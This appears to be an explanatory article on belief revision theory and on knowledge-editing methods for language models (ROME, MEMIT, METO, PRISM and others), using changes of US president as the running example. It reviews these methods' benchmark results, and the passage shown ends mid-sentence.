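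Two of the causes predict a positive value for the second term, but researchers could distinguish them by the names the model gives. A model that recalls only the first term should name B or nobody, while one that expects a new person should name someone who has never held the office. Testing for the label requires another question, such as one about an event during the gap, to see whether the answer calls the sitting holder "former". Testing for confusion between persons and presidencies requires questions about numbers. Researchers should also ask when each person held the office.

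If models got 20 percent of questions wrong for ordinary successions and 30 percent wrong for returns, the test would need about 290 cases of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Too few national leaders have returned to office recently to provide that many cases, so most of the returns would have to involve mayors, coaches, company heads and other officials. Models often know little about such people, so it is important to check first that a model can name both A and B for at least one date each.

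Training small models on invented offices would avoid this shortage. Researchers could write equal numbers of sentences for each term and change only whether the third holder is A or C. Half the models could train on text that uses "former" for A during B's term, and the other half on text without that word. If only the first half produced "former" for A after A returned to office, the label in the training text would be the cause of the error.

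## What belief revision theory says about a change of office holder

Someone who believes that Trump is president and then reads that Biden is president can't accept both claims if the office has only one holder. Either they were wrong about Trump all along, or the presidency has passed to Biden since they last checked. Theorists of rational belief change distinguish these cases because the two can require different changes to the person's other beliefs.

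### Belief sets and the AGM postulates

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents a person's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. If K contains "Trump is president" and "there is only one president at a time", it also contains "Biden is not president". Nobody works out every consequence of their beliefs, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes a belief set as what a person is committed to believing.

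A belief set can change in three ways. In the table, Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of".

| Operation | Effect | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Adds φ and removes nothing | K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}) |
| Contraction | Removes φ and adds nothing | K ÷ φ |
| Revision | Adds φ and removes whatever conflicts with it | K * φ |

*Belief Revision I The AGM Theory* (2013) explains revision as a contraction followed by an expansion:

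K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

The contraction is the difficult part. Let φ be "Biden is president". Its negation is in K because it follows from the belief that Trump is president together with the one-president rule, so one of those two must be removed. Logic doesn't determine which. A person could keep the belief about Trump, drop the rule and conclude that the country now has two presidents. To avoid this, they need to rank their beliefs by how firmly they hold them, with the rule above any belief about who the president is.

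Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson did not prescribe one method of revision. They listed conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable method should meet. This is the list as Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, give it:

| Postulate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K * φ is a belief set | The result contains all its own consequences |
| φ ∈ K * φ | The result contains the new sentence |
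| K * φ ⊆ K + φ | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not |
| If ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K * φ | If φ doesn't contradict K, no old belief is lost |
| K * φ is inconsistent only if φ is a contradiction | Consistent news leaves the beliefs consistent |
| If φ and ψ are equivalent, K * φ = K * ψ | The wording makes no difference |
| K * (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K * φ) + ψ | Learning φ and ψ together adds nothing to learning φ and then adding ψ |
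| If ¬ψ ∉ K * φ, then (K * φ) + ψ ⊆ K * (φ ∧ ψ) | It loses nothing either, if ψ fits with the result of learning φ |

The two postulates that compare K * φ with K + φ imply that revision is the same as expansion when the new sentence φ is consistent with K.

Belief revision theory aims for minimal change, keeping as many old beliefs as possible, but its postulates enforce this only weakly. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, points out that they permit a method that discards all earlier beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. Someone using this method could learn that Biden is president and forget that Paris is the capital of France. In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed an extra postulate to prevent this. If a person's beliefs divide into parts about unrelated subjects, new information about one part should not change the others.

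### Revision and update

According to Freund and Lehmann, AGM assumes that the world does not change. That suits a physicist correcting a theory, because the laws of physics stay the same during the experiments, but a handover changes the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), argued that a change in the world needs a separate operation with its own postulates, which they called update. One of their examples is the database instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%", which does not imply that the old salary was a mistake.

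The two operations can give different answers to the same news. Suppose a reader knows that a politician holds exactly one of two posts, finance minister (P) or party leader (Q), but not which. The reader then learns that she is finance minister. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of posts:

| World | Finance minister (P) | Party leader (Q) | Before the news | After revision | After update |
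|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 2 | No | Yes | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| 4 | No | No | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Revision is the right choice if the news describes the same moment as the reader's earlier belief. The news is consistent with that belief, because she is finance minister in world 1. Revision is therefore just expansion, which keeps world 1 and drops world 2. She holds exactly one post, finance minister, so she is not party leader.

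Update is the right choice if the prime minister has just appointed her. The reader works out what the appointment would change in each world that seemed possible. In world 1 she is already finance minister, so nothing changes. In world 2 she is party leader but not finance minister. The nearest world where she is finance minister is world 3, where she holds both posts, because it differs from world 2 in only one fact. World 1 differs from world 2 in two facts, since she would also have to give up the party leadership. The reader doesn't know whether she started in world 1 or world 2, so worlds 1 and 3 both remain possible, and she is finance minister but may or may not be party leader.

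In symbols, with [K] for the set of worlds where everything in K is true:

[K * P] = the P-worlds that rank highest in plausibility, given K

[K ⋄ P] = the P-worlds nearest to w, collected over every w in [K]

The result of an update depends on which states of the world count as close to the original one. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, either a book or a magazine is on a table, and a robot puts the book on the floor. Aravanis shows that their postulates allow a measure of distance under which this update also moves the magazine onto the table. He proposes requiring that updates leave unrelated facts unchanged, and adjusts this condition to allow for causes and effects.

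Public offices need that adjustment. A US senator who becomes president has to give up the Senate seat, so "not Q" would be the correct result of an update for those two posts. A finance minister, however, may be able to stay on as party leader.

Revision and update often give the same result for the presidency. A reader who is certain that Trump is president starts from a single possible world, and either operation can lead to the world where Biden is president. The sentence "Biden is president" therefore doesn't show whether the reader corrected a mistake or learned of a handover.

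Update also handles the timing of changes badly. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern describe a woman who parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. She comes out, sees the car where she left it, and later notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband may have borrowed the car while she was inside. But in Friedman and Halpern's model of update, changes happen as late as possible, so the fuel must have disappeared after she came out. Likewise, someone who knew a company's chief executive in 2018, heard nothing for years and learned a new name in 2026 would date the handover to just before the news.

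This gets worse when a former holder returns to office. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, as in AGM revision, news that a person already believes changes nothing. Someone who stopped following the news in 2018 and heard in 2026 that Trump is president would keep exactly the beliefs they had and have no hint that Biden had held the office.

### Trump, Biden, Trump as a sequence of reports

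AGM puts few limits on how one revision relates to the next. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that this permits improper responses to a sequence of observations, and they proposed four more postulates. In the table, ψ arrives first and φ second.

| Postulate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C1: if φ entails ψ, then K * ψ * φ = K * φ | A more specific report makes the earlier one redundant |
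| C2: if φ entails ¬ψ, then K * ψ * φ = K * φ | If the later report contradicts the earlier one, the result is as if the earlier one had never arrived |
| C3: if ψ ∈ K * φ, then ψ ∈ K * ψ * φ | If φ alone would lead to belief in ψ, hearing ψ first doesn't prevent that |
| C4: if ¬ψ ∉ K * φ, then ¬ψ ∉ K * ψ * φ | If φ alone would not lead to disbelief in ψ, hearing ψ first doesn't cause it |

Freund and Lehmann proved that C2 contradicts AGM if revision depends only on the belief set. Let ψ be a contradiction and φ a sentence that is always true. Then φ entails ¬ψ, so C2 requires K * ψ * φ = K * φ. Revising a consistent K by φ changes nothing, so the right side is K. But revising any K by a contradiction gives the set of all sentences, so the left side is the same for every K. All consistent belief sets would therefore have to be identical.

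*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) describes Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version, which applies to epistemic states instead. An epistemic state E includes a ranking of all possible worlds by plausibility, and its belief set is written Bel(E). Two people can have the same beliefs but different rankings, so they can react differently to the same news.

Now take someone who believes in 2018 that Trump is president (T). They later read that Biden is president (B), and later still that Trump is. If nothing can overturn the one-president rule, T entails ¬B, and so

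Bel(E * B * T) = Bel(E * T) = Bel(E)

C2 gives the first equality, and the second holds because the person already believed T in 2018. After the two later reports, the person believes exactly what they believed at the start, with no record of Biden's term.

Other beliefs can go with it. Suppose that in 2018 the person also believed that Mike Pence was vice president, and that the 2021 report named both Biden and Kamala Harris. The 2025 report mentions only Trump. For update, the table measures distance by the number of offices whose holder changes:

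| After | Revision with C2 | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs, 2018 | Trump and Pence | Trump and Pence |
| "Biden is president and Harris is vice president" | Biden and Harris | Biden and Harris |
| "Trump is president" | Trump and Pence | Trump and Harris |

JD Vance has been vice president since January 2025, so both results are wrong, but revision with C2 has gone back to Pence, who left office in 2021. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) explains that under C2, learning a sentence does not change the relative order of the worlds where that sentence is false. The worlds where the 2021 report is false therefore keep their 2018 order, with Trump and Pence at the top, which is why Pence returns.

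Under Parikh's postulate, the belief that Harris is vice president would remain, since the 2025 report is not about the vice presidency. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki examine such conflicts between his postulate and those of Darwiche and Pearl in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*.

Update gives the correct president at every step, but it too keeps no record of earlier beliefs. So if the sentences are undated, neither operation can show who was president in 2022.

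### How dates remove the contradiction

Friedman and Halpern argue that belief revision can apply to a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence doesn't change. "The block is on the table" can become false, so they replace each sentence p with a family of sentences, "p is true at time m", one for each time m. "The block is on the table at time 0" keeps its truth value even if the block later moves.

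Let T(2018) mean that Trump is president in mid-2018, and so on. T(2018), B(2022) and T(2026) are all true together, so none of them contradicts the others and each revision is only an expansion:

K * T(2018) * B(2022) * T(2026) = K + T(2018) + B(2022) + T(2026)

With dated sentences, adding Trump's return doesn't remove the belief that Biden was president. The order of the reports also stops mattering, because adding the same three sentences in any order gives the same belief set. Rereading an article from 2018 adds T(2018), which is already in the set. Without dates, Yadav's memory system for software facts treated such a repetition as a change back to the old value.

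Friedman and Halpern also prove more generally that adding dates to the sentences of a system that follows the update postulates produces a system that nearly meets their requirements for revision. The main exception is that some possible histories may not be ranked relative to each other, which some variants of AGM allow. Much of the difference between revision and update therefore comes from the choice of formal language.

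One remaining source of conflict is the assumption that a president stays in office until there is news to the contrary. A person who assumes this in 2018 believes T(2022) as well as T(2018). The report B(2022) contradicts T(2022), so the person withdraws that belief but keeps T(2018). Similarly, in the event calculus, a new event can cause an earlier conclusion to be withdrawn. In 2026 the person has to drop the assumption that Biden is still in office, but again keeps all the dated reports.

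Two reports can still conflict if they are about the same date. If one source has Biden taking office on 20 January 2021 and another has him taking office a day later, at least one of them is wrong, and the person has to revise their beliefs, in the original sense of revision. Dates therefore let the person tell a correction from a handover.

### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. An edit request usually pairs a prompt with the desired answer, such as "The president of the United States is" and "Biden". It doesn't include a date or indicate whether the old answer was a mistake or has become outdated.

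Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing is a form of belief revision and inherits its unsolved problems. They list twelve open problems, five of which concern what a model should believe after an edit:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The right conclusion depends on background beliefs | How far a green apple supports "all ravens are black" depends on how many unseen objects there are |
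| The news fits many possible worlds | If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, where do they live? |
| Some edits have consequences nobody can work out | The moon is made of cheese |
| The request lacks context | "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or evidence |
| Consistency takes computing time | An agent that checks every consequence never gets on with its task |

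An edit such as "Biden is no longer president" can fit many possible worlds because it doesn't determine who is president now. Three further problems concern test data. One is that most tests replace a true answer with a false one, which doesn't show how well a method fixes real errors. Hase and colleagues suggest using facts from after a model's training cutoff, and recent handovers would qualify.

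To measure how far an edited model falls short, they built a small world in which the right response to any edit can be calculated. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that, for instance, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from these facts, with some noise, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them. It learned over 90 percent of the facts.

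The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model that counts sentences. If n(o) is the number of sentences that give o as the object for a subject and relation, its probability for o is

P(o) = (1 + n(o)) / (sum of 1 + n over all possible objects)

For a dependent fact, it averages over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit raises the probability that someone attended a certain university to 0.95. If 60 percent of its graduates are politicians, compared with 10 percent of people from the other possible schools, the probability that this person is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.58. (These numbers are invented.) In the experiment, an edit counted as either 1,000 new sentences or just enough new sentences to raise the new fact's probability to at least 0.95.

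The researchers tested 5,000 edits, made by a light form of fine-tuning on MLP weights. The table gives the share of the language model's answers that matched the ideal reasoner's, before and after the edit:

| Question | All edits | Edits that should change the dependent fact |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| The dependent fact, same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
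| The edited relation, another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| The dependent relation, another subject | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

The edits worked and did little damage to facts about other subjects, but the model almost never inferred their consequences. For example, one edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. A model that keeps its old answer will be wrong whenever the right answer changes, so the fall from 97 to 1 percent probably doesn't mean that the model forgot anything.

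The model also assigned different probabilities to a sentence and to the statement that the sentence is true. The gap averaged 0.40 before the edits and 0.52 after. Its errors with "not", "and" and "or" hardly changed, so the edits did not cause them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with a better grasp of logic might do better. They also tried only one editing method, so the 1 percent figure is better evidence of how badly editing can fail than of how badly it usually fails.

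### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

All this assumes that a language model has beliefs. Hase and colleagues discuss the objection that the model only simulates the people who wrote its training text. Such a model could answer "Trump" when it imitates a reporter from 2018 and "Biden" when it imitates one from 2022, without contradicting itself. It would then be unclear whose beliefs an edit is supposed to change, and an edit that works in one context might fail in another. On a related view, the model is a database with no aim of being consistent, and any contradictions in it are the fault of the people who built it.

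One reply is that training from human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers, which gives a model a somewhat coherent view of the world. Some philosophers consider that enough for the model to have beliefs of its own. But nobody knows how much coherence this training produces, and models remain less coherent than people.

Even if models have beliefs, a few steps of training on "The president is Biden" may not engage any ability to revise them. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, so a model never has to replace an old belief with a new one. But models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable during fine-tuning, which is some evidence that training can engage such an ability. It is also unclear how to edit a degree of confidence. A model can express 80 percent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit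 might change only one of these.

The objection matters more for explaining failures than for judging answers. If a chatbot names Biden as president and Trump as commander-in-chief for the same date, at least one answer is wrong, whether or not the chatbot believes either.

### What models do when evidence is withdrawn

Some tests put the new information in the conversation instead of the weights. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) examines a case close to contraction, in which a user withdraws a piece of evidence without asserting the opposite. In the simplest task, the model must choose among three candidates with scores. It should choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The model chooses B, who has priority, and the user then withdraws that priority. The answer should then change unless B also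 has the highest score.

The researchers tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and three others. bAbI tests the tracking of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "Reasoning" means the model wrote a brief explanation before its second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change | Should change, with reasoning |
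|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, the models often dropped a correct answer when one of the two reasons for it no longer held, although the other was still in the conversation. In some written explanations, they seemed to treat the candidate who had lost priority as disqualified. The exception was bAbI, where models without reasoning did worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same.

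A model could make the same mistake when a former holder returns to office. Suppose a user gives a model an article from 2018 and a report of the January 2025 inauguration, both naming Trump as president, and then withdraws the article because it is out of date. Trump is still the right answer because of the inauguration report. A model that abandons a conclusion whenever someone withdraws part of the evidence for it might go back to answering Biden.

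Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped little. Across five of the models and all four tasks, this instruction raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning on examples of withdrawn evidence worked much better on the same kind of task, but the gains on other kinds of tasks were modest and varied between models.

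Park, Lim and Choi mention other recent tests that cover different parts of the problem. DEFREASING (2025) deals with how new evidence affects the properties that things inherit from their category. STALE (2026) tests whether AI agents detect that later observations have made a stored memory invalid. For example, a stored note that "Biden is president" became invalid on 20 January 2025.

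## Editing a model's weights when an office changes hands

When a new president takes office, a developer can retrain a model on newer text, which is expensive, or edit a few of its weights so that it names the new person. The best-known editing methods make a model answer "Biden" instead of "Trump" almost every time, but they usually make it give the same answer when asked who was president in 2018. Since 2023, researchers have been looking for edits that add the new president but keep the former one for earlier dates.

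### How an edit replaces one answer with another

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues presented it together with their tracing experiments, which led them to edit an MLP in the middle layers. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an MLP's output at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the right answer's probability, compared with at most 1.6 for restoring attention's output.

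ROME treats the second of the MLP's two matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. When the model reads "United States", the key is the vector that enters W, and the value is the vector that comes out, which carries information about the country. To compute the key, ROME takes 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, puts "United States" after each, and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token.

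Next it looks for a new value. Without changing any weights yet, it uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model complete "The president of the United States is" with "Biden". The search also penalizes any change in how the model completes "The United States is a", so that the country keeps its other properties. Then ROME changes W:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

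| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, Ŵ | The matrix before and after the edit |
| k\* | The key for the subject, "United States" |
| v\* | The new value, which makes the model answer "Biden" |
| Wk\* | The old value, which made it answer "Trump" |
| C | A summary of which keys occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia |
| Λ | The difference between the new and old values, divided by a number |
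| ᵀ | Turns a column of numbers into a row |

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edited matrix returns the new value for "United States". For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The fraction is 1 when k equals k\* and close to 0 when the two have little in common. This is why an edit about the United States can leave facts about France unchanged. It also explains why an edit meant for one year can affect prompts about another. Suppose the key is (10, 1) in a prompt about 2022 and (10, −1) in one about 2018, and that C makes no difference. An edit made with the first key then applies to the second at 99/101, or 98 percent, of its full strength. ROME also averages the key over random preceding texts so that the edit works whatever comes before the subject, which can include "In 2018,".

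MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The change to each matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts side by side, R contains the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ has the same role as C, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect existing facts. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time with MEMIT and 21 percent with ROME, which made its edits one after another.

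*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) distinguishes ROME from MEMIT by strictness. ROME requires the key to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts. If an edit assigned both a "Trump" value and a "Biden" value to the same key, the squared error would be smallest at their average, which might not reliably produce either name. MEMIT's definition of a valid batch avoids this by forbidding two different objects for the same subject and relation. A list of presidents since 2009 is therefore not a valid batch unless the dates become part of the subject or relation.

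### What happens to the former holder

In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an office's history a model retains after an edit. Their benchmark, AToKe, has 8,820 chains of dated facts from YAGO, a database that draws on Wikipedia. A typical chain is Obama, Trump, Biden. They kept only subjects and relations that GPT-J seemed to have learned, and started each chain at the latest fact GPT-J recalled. Because the data end in 2022, they added an invented successor to every chain to give future models something new to learn.

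After each edit, the researchers asked four kinds of question: about the new holder with dates ("from 2017 to 2021"), about the "current" holder, about the former holder with dates, and about the "previous" holder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a single edit. Its second and fourth rows are for METO, a remedy the researchers also proposed.

| Method | New, by date | "Current" | Former, by date | "Previous" |
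|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 78.88 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 74.07 | 30.31 | 24.32 |

ROME almost always added the new holder to the model but almost always lost the former one. The edit prompts included the dates, so missing dates don't explain the loss. When the researchers edited a whole chain step by step and then asked about all the earlier holders, ROME scored 0.26 percent on historical recall. Extending the current holder's term to a later year, which doesn't require a new name, worked 99.93 percent of the time.

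METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective) writes both the old fact and the new one into the model, each with its dates. It also trains the model to give the dates as answers, for example by completing "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". With ROME, this raised historical recall by about 18 percentage points with almost no drawback. With MEMIT, it raised historical recall by 28 points but lowered recall of the new holder by 13 points.

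Yin and colleagues suggest that METO suits methods that can write several facts at once. The arithmetic above supports this. If ROME writes two facts under almost the same key, the second edit replaces the value from the first, whereas MEMIT produces a compromise that fits both facts imperfectly.

AToKe has weaknesses as a test of offices. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, found that 83 percent of its chains are about which team an athlete plays for. They also used several wordings of each question to check whether GPT-J could recall each old fact but not the new one. Only 144 of 8,819 chains passed, so GPT-J may never have reliably recalled some of the history that the edits seemed to destroy. On the chains that passed, they report historical recall of 29.9 percent instead of 20.3. They attribute both figures to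 their own method in the caption, but the lower one and its matching score for new facts are identical to Yin and colleagues' results for ROME with METO, so the comparison may mix two methods.

### Fitting one value to several dates

PRISM Edit, which Huang and colleagues introduced in July 2026, starts from their finding that the subject's state in the early layers is nearly the same for every date. If k_new and k_old are the keys for the same subject under a new and an old date, and ΔW is the change to the matrix, then

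|ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old| ≤ |ΔW| × |k_new − k_old|

Here |ΔW| is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any vector. When the two keys are almost equal, the right side is small, so the edit has to add nearly the same vector for both dates. Huang and colleagues conclude that one edit cannot produce both a "Biden" value for 2022 and a "Trump" value for 2018, whatever method computes it.

The inequality is correct, but it shows only that separating the dates takes a larger change to the weights. Separation is impossible only if the keys are exactly equal. The earlier keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) each have a length of about 10 and differ by a vector of length 2. Adding a vector d under one date and nothing under the other needs a ΔW of size at least |d|/2, while adding d under both needs only about |d|/10. Separating the dates therefore takes a change about five times as large, which is more likely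 to damage other facts.

PRISM avoids the problem by looking for a single value that later layers can turn into different names, depending on the date. For the 2021 handover, it would search for a vector δ to add to the subject's state that minimizes

L(Biden | 2022) + 2L(Trump | 2018) + 2L(Biden | no date) + Ω(δ)

L(name | date) is the negative log of the probability that the model gives the name when the prompt has that date and δ is in place. Ω(δ) is a penalty that keeps δ small and limits side effects. The weights of 2 are the researchers' default. PRISM then writes the resulting value into the early MLPs (layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3).

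When the vectors were inserted directly into Llama 3's state at layer 8, without editing any weights, the model answered all three kinds of prompt correctly for 98 of 100 invented changes. With vectors optimized only for the new answer, it did so for one. This is good evidence that a suitable vector usually exists. Writing the vectors into the weights was less reliable, and the edited model got both dated answers right for 74 of the same 100 changes. In 25 of the 26 failures, the vector had worked when inserted directly. After the failed edits, the model got the new answer wrong more often than the old one.

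The researchers' main benchmark is TimeConflict, the Wikidata dataset that also supplied the facts for their tracing. They edited 1,000 of its 22,708 changes into Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. An answer counted as correct only if the text the model generated contained the correct name.

| Method | New, by date | Old, by date | Both right | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
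| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |

AlphaEdit is a later method related to MEMIT that restricts the weight change to directions that don't disturb stored facts. ROME scored 0.0 in every column, probably because damage accumulated over hundreds of consecutive edits, since *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME's edits all work until the model suddenly breaks down.

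PRISM nearly doubled the share of changes with both answers right, but still got at least one wrong in five of every eight. Its largest gain was on undated questions, partly because it trained on them and the other methods didn't. In a trial on 100 changes, dropping the undated prompt from the training objective cut PRISM's score on undated questions from 74 to 39 percent, while the share of changes with both dated answers right rose from 59 to 61 percent.

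The unedited model gave the old answer for only 15.7 percent of these changes, so PRISM's success on old dates came mostly from teaching the model old answers rather than preserving answers it already gave. The same is true of any method that needs the former holder's name and dates as input. Heads of state and government are also a small part of the sample, accounting for 78 of the 1,000 changes, compared with 231 about employers.

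Results on other models complicate the case against separate edits:

| Model | Both right, AlphaEdit | Both right, PRISM | No date, AlphaEdit | No date, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6.7 | 47.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.2 | 41.2 | 22.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J | 95.3 | 97.7 | 48.0 | 91.2 |

AlphaEdit received the old and new facts as two independent edits, and in GPT-J it got both right 95 percent of the time, which the inequality was supposed to rule out. Either GPT-J's keys for different dates are far enough apart, or the compromise between the two values happened to work for both. Huang and colleagues didn't test which explanation is correct.

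### Storing a separate change for each date

SPIKE, Zhao and colleagues' method, keeps the dates apart by storing them outside the matrix. For each new fact, it computes small vectors to add to the model's internal state at the start date, the end date and the subject, and stores them in a table indexed by subject, relation and dates. When a question matches an entry, SPIKE adds the stored vectors near the top of the network, in layer 27 of GPT-J. When nothing matches, the original model answers. If the question gives an exact day that isn't in the table, SPIKE tries the month and then the year, requiring a closer match on the relation each time.

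The MTKE benchmark gives dates by day, month or year. When the dates of old and new facts were equally precise, SPIKE scored 84.4 percent on new answers and 85.0 percent on old ones. ROME with METO scored 91.2 percent on new answers and 19.1 percent on old ones, and MEMIT with METO scored 85.4 and 26.6 percent. When the precision was mixed, SPIKE's scores fell to 75.7 percent on new answers and 80.7 percent on old ones.

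The historical scores on MTKE have to be interpreted differently from those on TimeConflict, because MTKE keeps only facts for which GPT-J gave the old answer correctly under every wording. The unedited model would therefore score close to 100 percent, so SPIKE's 85 percent means that it lost some correct historical answers, though far fewer than the alternatives did. SPIKE also depends on finding a date in the question, and its published matching procedure has no step for questions without one.

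### When one fact changes more than once

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that the original fact stays encoded even after a successful overwriting edit, and that the edit suppresses it by drawing too much attention to the edited subject. A mask trained on a small set of edits could recover original answers for other edited facts.

Old answers can also return without anyone trying to recover them. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a small set of extra weights, to teach Llama 3.1 8B one set of facts and then a different set of facts. Old answers that had seemed gone came back in 11.5 percent of cases. Their method, CoRSA, reduced this to 3.7 percent. It trains the model to prefer the new answer over the old one by a wide margin, and looks for weights where small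 later changes do little harm.

On AToKe's chains of successive changes, CoRSA learned 98.0 percent of the updates, about the same as ordinary LoRA training (97.5 percent), but it forgot fewer of the facts that the updates did not concern (27.5 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for LoRA). Its aim is wrong for offices, because after a handover it lowers the probability of the previous holder's name, which is still the right answer for earlier dates. If that person returns to office, the next update has to raise the probability of the same name again.

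An edited model may also contradict itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, found that edited versions of Llama 3.1 stated the new fact and then denied it in 4 to 29 percent of answers to direct questions, depending on the editing method. When the researchers forced an unedited Qwen model to begin its answer with the new fact, it went on to deny the fact 95.6 percent of the time. Giving the model a short story that explained the change cut this to 6.6 percent. The researchers then trained models to behave without the story as they had with it.

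Most of these tests used invented changes, such as the Eiffel Tower moving to Rome, which a model is right to reject. The rates for a real handover may be much lower. Supplying the story is still sensible, because "Biden won the 2020 election and took office on 20 January 2021" gives the date of the change and leaves Trump's first term intact.

The closest experiment to a return to office is in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which changed a fact to a false answer and then changed it back. The facts had several right answers, such as the awards a person has received, and both edits concerned only one of them. In GPT-J, the ROME edits succeeded in over 99 percent of cases, but they did not restore the model to its original state, because 67 to 79 percent of the other right answers ended up less probable than before the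 first edit. Using MEMIT to write three right answers together cut that share to 2 to 4 percent, although the edits then succeeded less often (94 percent in the easier version of the test and 80 percent in the harder one).

*OneEdit* (2024) proposes removing the earlier edit before writing the next. The system keeps a list of facts alongside the model and stores the weight change for each edit, so it can subtract the old change exactly. This prevents remnants of old edits from building up, but the model also loses what it learned from the first edit.

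### Trump to Biden, then Biden to Trump

Take a model whose training text stops in mid-2020, and suppose that its developer makes one overwriting edit in January 2021 and another in January 2025. Let k be the key for "United States", and let v_B and v_T be values that produce "Biden" and "Trump". Write a for C⁻¹k divided by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, so that aᵀk = 1. ROME's formula gives

W₁ = W + (v_B − Wk)aᵀ

W₂ = W₁ + (v_T − W₁k)aᵀ

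After the first edit, W₁k is v_B. Substituting this into the second line gives

W₂ = W + (v_B − Wk)aᵀ + (v_T − v_B)aᵀ = W + (v_T − Wk)aᵀ

Biden's value has cancelled out. The final matrix is the same as if the developer had never made the first edit and had simply written "Trump" over "Trump". Real edits would leave some residue, because ROME computes the key from random texts each time and MEMIT changes several layers. But nothing in the formula tries to keep Biden. If the edits apply equally to every date, the answers are:

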